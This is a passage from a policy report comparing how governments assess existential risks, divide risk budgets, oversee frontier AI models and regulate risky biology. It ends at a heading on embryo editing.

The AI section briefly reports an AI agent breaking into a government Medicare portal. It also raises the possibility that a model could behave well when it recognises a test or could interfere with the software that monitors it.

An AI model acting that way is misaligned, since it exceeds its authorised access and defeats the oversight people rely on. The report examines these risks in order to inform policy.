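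The AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they can still be used to test the forecasters. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the short-term questions whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but one reached it in July 2025. The experts did better on AI progress, but neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with how worried they were about extinction.

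That last result is the most awkward for policy. The worried forecasters were neither better nor worse than the others at predicting the near future, so a government has hardly any basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The errors on AI progress should make people less comfortable with the low figure, but faster progress doesn't by itself show how likely AI is to kill everyone.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), another of the institute's studies, is closer to what a budget office needs to know. In it, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI models could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies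 also adopted a package of safeguards, including screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

All three figures could be badly wrong. Most of the participants expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so in spring 2025. Still, the difference between 1.5% and 0.4% is an estimate of what a policy would achieve, which a probability of doom alone doesn't provide.

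### Whether AI probabilities should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, or of anything similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork.

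Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's good track record doesn't make the guess reliable. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions about elections and wars, where they have plenty of past cases to draw on. Their skill at very small probabilities is much harder to check. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 0.1% will both look right nearly every time, and it would take hundreds of similar events to tell which is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that it is illegitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom for reasons that those people can reasonably reject.

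The 2025 accuracy results mostly support them on forecasting, but their argument also applies to risks other than AI. Nobody has a good reference class for a full nuclear war either, and the estimates RAND collected range from near zero to more than 80%. Few people would conclude that a government should ignore nuclear war until someone narrows that range. A finance ministry that refuses to choose a probability still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is tiny or the money would do no good.

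Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model for estimating them, have a better answer. They start with the plans a government might adopt and test each one against a wide range of possible futures to find out where it fails. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of those futures, even if another plan would be best in the future that looks most likely. The government then watches for signs that it has misjudged the situation and changes the plan if it finds them.

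Willis and colleagues recommended this approach for the hazards they covered. It still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which futures to test, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. But it often allows two officials who put the risk from AI at 3% and 0.3% to agree on what to do, because some measures are worth having at either figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the existential risk were negligible. Disagreement remains over measures that are justified only if the risk is high, such as a ban on training larger models. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that no forecast is good enough to justify such a ban. Someone who takes the high forecasts seriously could answer that waiting for a better forecast is also risky. Both sides can use methods for deep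 uncertainty to work out how high the risk would have to be to justify the ban, but not whether it is that high.

### How governments rate their risks

Many governments already compare unlike risks in a national risk register, usually by rating each one for likelihood and impact. Britain publishes a register based on a more detailed classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", then score its likelihood and impact, each from one to five.

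These scales work well for floods but badly for existential risks. In the 2023 edition, the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000. That edition's worst-case pandemic would kill up to 840,000 people in Britain, but it got the same score for deaths as a disaster that would kill 1,500. Each band's upper limit was about five times that of the band below. At that rate, the scale would have needed about six more bands to cover the death of everyone in the country.

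The likelihood scale also did not distinguish between very unlikely events. Its lowest band covered anything below 0.2% over the assessment period, which was five years for accidents and natural hazards. RAND's frequency for supereruptions implies about 0.03% over five years. An eruption that ruined harvests around the world would therefore appear alongside much smaller disasters in the corner of the chart for rare but severe events. The register is still useful, but a body for existential risk could not simply use its scores to divide up money.

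New Zealand also has a national risk register, but keeps it secret. *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), by the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, explains why outsiders need to see how such assessments work. It uses a sample set of risks to show that the ranking changes with the period assessors consider, the scenario they pick for each hazard, how heavily they discount future harm and the rule they use to combine scores. It also finds that national assessments leave out nearly all of the largest risks, though these would rank highly even if assessors counted only harm to people alive today.

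Readers of the British register can see that its top band starts at 1,000 deaths and object to it, but New Zealanders can't check for a similar mistake because the equivalent details are secret. A frank account of which attacks would work best could help an attacker, which is a reason to withhold some entries. But publishing the number of years over which officials assess earthquake risk seems unlikely to help one.

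The United States decided to create its own register soon after RAND finished. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued that March, gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would quantify the risks and inform federal budget priorities. This links risk ratings to money more directly than anything in the 2022 act. The order also requires officials to review the register at least every four years, which suits AI much better than every ten.

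The register's scope is narrower, however. It covers "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, connected systems and the people who use them. Read literally, this excludes accidents. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory by mistake would be neither natural nor malign, and neither would an AI system that did harm while pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

The 240 days ran out in November 2025. In June 2026 the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still described the register as something to be put into practice. The strategy was also about a year late under the same order. It calls on officials to quantify risk using realistic assessments and not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and says the all-hazards approach has reached the limit of its usefulness. It mentions neither the 2022 act nor RAND's assessment.

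This is close to the opposite of what Congress asked for, since the act requires a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones. But the strategy's wording is open to interpretation. A supereruption is extreme but not speculative, because geologists have found the remains of several. The White House also wants the federal government to concentrate on events that no state could manage alone, and every risk on Congress's list would qualify. Officials could therefore cite the strategy to justify either continuing work on these risks or stopping it.

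There is little public sign that the assessment has led to anything else. The act requires officials to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to the federal government's operational plans. Once the strategy is in place, FEMA has a year under the U.S. Code to test it in a national exercise, so a delay in writing the strategy also delays the exercise.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *National Level Exercises* (July 2026) describes FEMA's recent exercises without mentioning the act. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii, made worse by cyberattacks in Guam. The exercise that began in April 2026 deals with the damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out with help from a transnational terrorist group. Both would be serious emergencies, but neither comes close to a global catastrophe. FEMA doesn't publish the results of these exercises, and some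 planning may be secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that nothing has happened.

### Dividing a budget

If a government put all these risks under one body with one budget, the body should spend each pound or dollar where it would remove the most risk. That may not be on the largest risk, which may be very hard to reduce. If the next pound would remove more risk from pandemics than from nuclear war, the body should move money from nuclear war to pandemics. As it does so, the best pandemic projects run out and each further pound removes less risk. The body should stop moving money when the next pound would remove as much risk in either place. Economists would call this equalising the marginal risk reduction.

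An invented example shows how it works. A body has 100 units to spend on three hazards, and wants to minimise the total chance of extinction over some period. Spending x units on a hazard leaves a risk of

r · exp(−x/k)

Here r is the risk before any spending, and k is how hard it is to reduce. Every k units cut the risk to about 37% of what it was. From this formula, the reduction from a little more spending is

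(r/k) · exp(−x/k) per unit

| Hazard | Risk before spending (r) | Difficulty (k) | Reduction per unit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 50 | 0.06 percentage points |
| B | 1% | 20 | 0.05 percentage points |
| C | 0.01% | 20 | 0.0005 percentage points |

With no spending, the risks add up to 4.01%. (Adding them ignores the chance of two catastrophes in the same period, but the error is tiny when the risks are this small.) The first units should go to A, until another unit there would reduce risk no more than the first unit on B. The body should then fund both, keeping their gains equal, which splits the whole budget into about 74 units for A and 26 for B. At that point, one more unit on either would remove about 0.014 percentage points. The first unit on C would remove only 0.0005 points, so C gets nothing.

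This split leaves a total risk of 0.97%. An equal split, which is roughly what might happen if nobody compared the hazards, leaves 1.73%, so on these numbers a central budget works much better.

But the body had to know r to choose the best split. Suppose the true risk from A is 0.3%, a tenth of the estimate. The split that seemed best then leaves a risk of 0.351%, while an equal split leaves 0.345%, so the body has done slightly worse than if it had not compared the hazards at all. An error of this size is quite possible, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI in the 2022 tournament differed by almost a factor of ten.

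This looks like a strong argument against central budgets, but it would be a poor reading of the numbers to stop there, because the body doesn't have to bet everything on one estimate. It could test several splits against both values of A, as the methods for deep uncertainty suggest:

| Units for A, B and C | Total risk left if A is 3% | Total risk left if A is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 74, 26, 0 | 0.97% | 0.35% |
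| 33, 33, 33 | 1.73% | 0.34% |
| 65, 35, 0 | 1.00% | 0.27% |
| 41, 59, 0 | 1.38% | 0.19% |

Giving 65 units to A and 35 to B does very slightly worse than the split designed for a large A if A is in fact large, and clearly better than that split if A is small. It also beats the equal split in both cases, as does the split in the last row, which is best if the lower figure is certain. People whose estimates of A differ tenfold can therefore still agree that an equal split is a mistake. It is a mistake because it gives a third of the budget to C, and the body can be confident of that only if it knows that C is small. Asteroids are the closest real example of such a risk, since astronomers have good evidence of how often large ones strike.

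The body might also pay to learn more about A before committing the money. Barrett applied this idea to global catastrophic risk in a 2017 paper, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also summarises, valuing research by how much it would improve later decisions. In the invented example, if the two values of A are equally likely, it would be worth giving up about six of the 100 units to learn which is correct. Research that could not change the split would be worth nothing for this purpose.

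The other number, k, may be harder to estimate than r. Forecasters argue about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much of that chance another $100 million would remove. If spending on A did nothing, the 74–26 split would leave a risk of 3.28% and the equal split 3.19%.

A small risk can also merit funding if its k is low. If one cheap telescope survey would deal with most of C, so that its k was 0.5 instead of 20, then C should get about a fifth of a unit. That is a tiny share of the budget, but a body that ranked hazards only by size would never spend it on C.

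Some measures reduce several risks at once, and these are the best reason to have a common budget. Willis and colleagues recommended favouring them because they lower the total cost and may give some protection against unforeseen hazards. If one unit of stored food cut both A and B by 0.01 percentage points, an office responsible only for A would turn it down, because its own projects remove 0.014 points per unit. An office responsible only for B would do the same. But the two reductions total 0.02 points, which is more than either office gets per unit from its own projects. A single body would see this, provided that its staff had reason to care about the total rather than only their own hazard. Two separate offices could also buy the food jointly, but someone would first have to show them the combined benefit.

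## Overseeing frontier AI from within a wider body

A body responsible for every existential risk would be well placed to buy supplies such as stored food, which help with several hazards. It would find frontier AI harder to oversee, because overseeing it requires detailed technical knowledge of products made by a handful of companies. The governments compared below have mostly given this work to AI specialists, cyber agencies or industry departments. California is a partial exception, since developers there report serious AI incidents to the office that handles wildfires and earthquakes.

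### How AI differs from the other hazards

The company that builds a new AI model holds most of the useful information about it, and outsiders may learn of a failure only if the company tells them. Astronomers, by contrast, can track an asteroid without anyone's permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's subsequent *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that developers see more of their models' abilities and emerging risks than anyone else, but that even they don't know the full extent of those risks. A government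 could therefore miss something important even if it obtained everything a developer knows.

The information also goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace an AI model within months. An office that spent a year hiring a team and designing a test could end up testing a model that few people still used.

Unlike a warhead or a virus, an AI system might also work against its inspectors itself, as hostile governments and terrorists do. It might behave well in a test because it recognised the test, or interfere with the software that monitors it. The British government is planning for this possibility. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an October press release from the Cabinet Office, lists loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, among the risks to essential services such as hospitals.

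### From notice to withdrawal

To oversee a model, a regulator first has to know that it exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. A general risk body could keep a register of models above a threshold, since this takes a legal duty to notify and a few people able to check the figures. Keeping the threshold up to date would be harder, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

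Notification required before release can also come too late, because companies use new models internally first. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. No national register would catch everything, though. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can be "an isolated island".

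Testing needs much rarer skills. Testers try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a pathogen, and check whether its safeguards hold. They need deep access to the model, plenty of computing power and enough experience to draw out abilities that a careless test would miss. Some tests also rely on secret information, because a public test of whether a model can help make nuclear weapons would teach people how to make them. Britain's AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts, and a general risk body would start with almost none. It would more likely know the virologists and grid engineers who can judge whether a model's advice would work.

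Even good testers can't show that a model is safe. Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient" in an interview for *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). Whoever receives the results needs to understand that a clean result may only mean the testers missed a problem.

Deciding whether to release a model requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a general body has a stronger claim to make that judgement. Its staff would be used to weighing a small chance of disaster against large benefits, and they could ask whether a model that helps attackers break into power stations would help defenders more. They would still depend on the testers for the facts. The general body could sensibly set the acceptable level of risk in advance and leave the specialists to determine whether a particular model exceeds it.

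Once people are using a model, its developer can see their requests, but the government usually can't. Few people would want officials reading millions of private conversations, so an overseer has to rely on the developer's summaries and needs the right to check them. Willis and colleagues list this kind of monitoring as a way to reduce AI risk, along with keeping the ability to modify or roll back a system that causes harm. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no developer monitoring its use. A general body could still watch for the effects, such as a cluster of odd infections or simultaneous failures at several utilities.

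The Medicare breach is a good test of the next step, incident reporting. The PM&C review found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed for a novel incident. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so the government did not consider its wider implications early on. PM&C recommended considering a legal duty to report within a set time, covering misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing something its developer didn't intend) as well as cyber incidents. A general risk body should be good at warning every department that needs to know, but it would need AI specialists on call to judge whether a strange report was trivial or an early sign of a much more serious problem.

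Planning for what to do after such a warning has barely begun. In RAND's table of ways to reduce each risk, Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because it is uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold. They listed measures for every other hazard, including stocks of food and medicine for nuclear war. The AI entry is understandable in an assessment built on evidence, but it is a poor guide for planners. If an AI system shut down a power grid, hospitals would need generators regardless of the system's objective. "Not applicable" better fits a lasting loss of human control, which might leave nobody able to respond.

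British officials have started with the more tractable cases. The Cabinet Office release describes work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Incident response is probably the part of AI oversight that would benefit most from a general body, since most of it would involve electricity, hospitals and public communication.

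Finally, someone needs the power to take a model out of use. A legal order is enough if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can cut off access, but it does little about copies that other people have downloaded. The overseer also needs to know who depends on the model, because abruptly withdrawing one that hospitals or network defenders use every day could cause an emergency. A general risk body is more likely to have that information than a team of model testers.

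### Where governments have put the work

| Place | Who tests models | Who receives incident reports | Who can stop or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Nobody under a dedicated AI law; ministers are considering a duty | No dedicated AI power |
| US federal government | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; National Security Agency for classified tests | No general legal duty to report | Commerce Department, in June 2026, through export controls |
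| EU | Developers; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | AI Office | European Commission |
| California | Developers | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody under SB 53; the attorney general can seek fines |
| Australia (planned) | AI Safety Institute | The government; the exact recipient is not yet clear | A new regulator will be able to seek penalties; ministers have not announced a power to withdraw |

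The American arrangement changed most during 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, runs classified tests, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

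Formally, this gives the government no veto. Another law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

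The episode shows that a government can withdraw a model quickly without a dedicated AI regulator. It is much less clear what would trigger another withdrawal. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). That month the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered. Developers outside the process can't tell what level of danger would lead the government to act, and neither can anyone trying to judge whether it acts consistently.

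The order is also mainly about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes instructions to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. The unpublished framework may go further, but an order written mainly to address cyberattacks is an uncertain basis for dealing with a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

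Britain's October measures have a similar limitation. Ministers have so far promised only to consider, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. A duty that covered only cyber incidents at essential services would miss many other dangerous failures. Responsibility has also shifted within the government. The science department led on AI earlier in the year, but the October announcements came from the Cabinet Office, the specialist agencies and two departments with new combinations of duties, one covering business and science and the other digital policy and culture.

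The EU comes closest to giving one body responsibility for the whole chain. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives notifications and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, impose fines and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. But the Act does not cover national security, and member states handle most emergency response. If a model caused a blackout, the Commission could order its recall, but national authorities would have to manage the emergency.

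California did roughly the reverse. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office already runs a round-the-clock warning centre and knows how to mobilise other agencies. But it has no comparable record in judging AI models, and SB 53 gives it no power to test or withdraw one. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report that an agent is spreading between computer systems, even if it has not yet put anyone in danger. Congress may also override parts of the state's approach. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

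Australia plans to divide AI oversight among three bodies. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft national standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, will assess models. A new regulator, announced in November 2026, will be able to penalise companies that break the rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the planned rules also require risk assessments and security controls throughout a model's development and use.

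Separating testing from punishment allows the institute's scientists to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they study, and the regulator's power to penalise the companies gives them a reason to cooperate. However, it also creates more bodies to coordinate. According to the broadcaster SBS, Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said that it would add bureaucracy.

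### The case for a body of its own

People who want a separate AI body can point to how much of the chain depends on specialist knowledge. Narayan made the historical case with Britain's early laws to protect children working in factories, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and Narayan concluded that new laws need institutions with deep expertise behind them. The example also shows that having the right kind of institution is not enough, since the inspectorate began with four people for thousands of mills.

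Skilled staff are the scarcest resource. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the announcement of Australia's regulator by asking where the plan was for finding people able to test models and investigate incidents. These people can probably earn far more at an AI company, but a specialist institute can offer them interesting problems and colleagues who understand those problems. It can also pass what it learns from one model to the team testing the next. A general body that spread them among its pandemic, nuclear and climate teams might lose many of them.

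A specialist body could also keep up with the companies more easily. PM&C recommended exploring secondments and technical placements with frontier developers. An official working beside a company's researchers would learn about a new technique months before it appeared in a formal report. A body responsible for volcanoes as well as AI would probably need a large AI division to maintain that sort of contact, and such a division would look much like a separate institute.

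### The case against leaving AI on its own

The best argument on the other side is that governments' desire to attract AI companies may affect the priorities of the body that oversees them. Australia's AI Safety Institute sits in the industry department, and its minister, Tim Ayres (2025), introduced it by promising that AI could "revitalise industry, boost productivity and lift the living standards of all Australians". The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration removed "Safety" from its name in 2025. The June order's statement of purpose begins with American leadership and the refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

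None of this proves that the testers are lenient, and the Commerce Department was the agency that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But the pressure to favour industry is real. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, reasoning that this would give the government more leverage over them. The companies might equally gain leverage, because ministers would hesitate to punish an employer they had worked hard to attract.

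An AI body could also neglect catastrophic risk without any pressure from companies, because AI affects so much else. In the same speech, Narayan spoke about children's future jobs, AI-generated intimate images and the British ban on social media for under-16s. Voters expect action on these serious subjects, and a minister responsible for all of them will have less time for a disaster that has never happened. Ahmed also reports that Narayan was more focused on cyber risk and thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to make AI an existential question. A minister may reasonably hold that view, but if the only body responsible for AI shares it, perhaps nobody else in government will have the job of checking it.

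AI also changes the other hazards. PM&C expects it to change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, and recommends that the agencies leading on each reassess their plans. A general body could ask each of its teams how AI changes its hazard. An AI institute could send its findings to other departments but could not require them to act.

However, a general body can neglect AI in its own way. Floods and disease outbreaks happen every year, and an emergency office that handles one badly draws immediate criticism. Its leaders could easily move staff from AI to the latest flood, leaving no one on the AI team who understands the newest models. Putting AI under a wider remit would protect work on its catastrophic risks only if the law or the budget also protected the AI team.

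### Putting institutions and resilience first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan want to direct more attention away from the models themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announce a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

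Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every human obstacle, and they note that this camp includes both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but think these need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central.

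They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a government that puts most of its effort into testing and release decisions will miss many of these models. It would do better to make power grids, laboratories and public services harder to damage. In British pilots, a small example of this approach, officials have used frontier AI to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government computer systems. Those repairs help whichever model an attacker uses. A wider risk body would suit this protective work well, since the AI institutes in the table have little authority over grids or laboratories.

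The central difficulty with this position is that if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences. An attacker with a capable model doesn't need to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal caused trouble without any change in Australian institutions. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Release decisions could therefore still help delay the most dangerous capabilities while governments strengthen their defences.

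How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI could automate AI research, which might make models improve much faster than institutions could respond. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. The researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. If later tests show the gap closing, the case for strong release controls will grow, and a body that had invested only in resilience would need testers it could not hire quickly. So even a government that agrees with Kapoor and colleagues today has a reason to keep a specialist institute at full strength.

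## Overseeing bioengineering for safety, security and ethics

Governments have overseen risky biology for about fifty years, far longer than they have overseen frontier AI. Most of them still divide the work among several kinds of reviewer, who ask different questions about the same experiment.

| Question | Field | Usual reviewer | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it escape? | Biosafety | Biosafety committee at the laboratory's own institution | Containment level |
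| Could someone misuse it? | Biosecurity | Funding agency, sometimes with security officials | Conditions on funding, or refusal; limits on access and publication |
| Is it right to do at all? | Bioethics | Ethics committee, or a regulator with legal powers | Approval, licence or ban |

Answering a question about the safety, security or ethics of bioengineering may not help with the other two. A well-run laboratory might be very unlikely to leak a virus, but a paper describing the work could still help a terrorist. An edited embryo isn't contagious and can't be turned into a weapon, yet many people think it would be wrong to let one grow into a child.

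### Asilomar and the committee that followed it

The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA dealt almost entirely with the risk of modified organisms escaping from the lab. It followed a voluntary research pause that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had proposed in 1974 so that scientists could discuss the hazards first. No experiment had harmed anyone, and Berg accepted that the pause might delay or even end some worthwhile research. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists kept to the pause.

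The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Critics have also suspected the scientists of acting early to avoid stricter outside rules. Even if they did, the pause was impressive because researchers held back their work before there was any evidence of harm.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at first reviewed the riskier experiments, then left most of them to local biosafety committees as scientists became more confident that the work was safe. According to ORF Middle East, Asilomar also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. These run from level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults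 ill, to level 4, for the most dangerous pathogens.

In the 1980s NIH's advisory committee took up gene therapy, one of the subjects that Asilomar had left out. Its members, who included non-scientists, discussed proposed trials in public and approved an early one in 1990. In 2019 NIH changed the committee's role. It also stopped requiring researchers to register gene therapy trials with the agency, because other regulators were already collecting much of the same information. By then the committee had considered both safety and ethics for about thirty years, which is some evidence that one body can review both, at least when it covers a single technology.

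NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers laboratory research on all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. Each local committee would need at least two members from outside the institution and have to publish its minutes. A new national centre would analyse accidents and near misses. The rules would also apply to privately funded work at any institution that takes NIH money. The public comment period closed in October 2026.

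### Research that others could misuse

Containment offers no protection against a dangerous result once it is published. Publishing such results became a public dispute in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how researchers on the virus voluntarily stopped work while the government wrote new rules.

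American policy has changed direction several times since. As Zimmer and Anthes (2025) recount, the government halted all federal funding in 2014 for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. The first Trump administration lifted the halt in 2017 and introduced a review procedure instead. The Biden White House then combined the rules for dual-use research with those for enhanced pathogens. The new rules covered more experiments than before but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

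The 2024 policy applied only to US government-funded research. In an assessment summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts thought it would establish strong oversight but wanted Congress to extend it to the riskiest pathogen research regardless of who funded it, which Congress did not do. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new and more harmful properties. He also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

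### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding any experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one or more of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and bringing back an extinct one. Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", or work elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

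The policy replaces the 2024 rules and the three earlier policies they built on. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on consequences. Anyone drafting a remit for existential risk has the same choice between naming hazards and setting a level of harm. Officials set the level low in this policy, so most of the research it stops could not come close to ending civilisation. A surge in hospital admissions that impaired the health system would count, and so could trade losses in an important farm commodity.

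The researcher applying for the grant first states in writing whether the experiment could meet the definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends the proposal to a single national board, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. The agency makes the final decision. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

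The policy calls the board an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The board's annual public reports may help answer the first question but will be less useful on the second, though the board must name its members.

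Scientists who want stricter controls are also uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for them, said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The wording leaves much to officials' judgment. An experiment counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and reviewers should weigh any benefit to vaccines or treatments against the harm, but the policy provides no scale for either judgment.

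The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban could stop research needed to detect and treat disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. The projects already on hold support this objection. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden global catastrophe.

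The suspensions last until the board exists and the agencies have issued guidance. The board was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November. UCLA told its researchers that for now they only needed to watch for work that might fall under the policy.

Private research remains the largest gap. A company that takes no federal money can ignore the policy, although doing so may affect its chances of getting federal funds later. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind once a year. Orders for synthetic DNA fall under a separate national policy. Officials have promised to explore broader controls, but they acknowledge in the policy that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

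### Editing embryos

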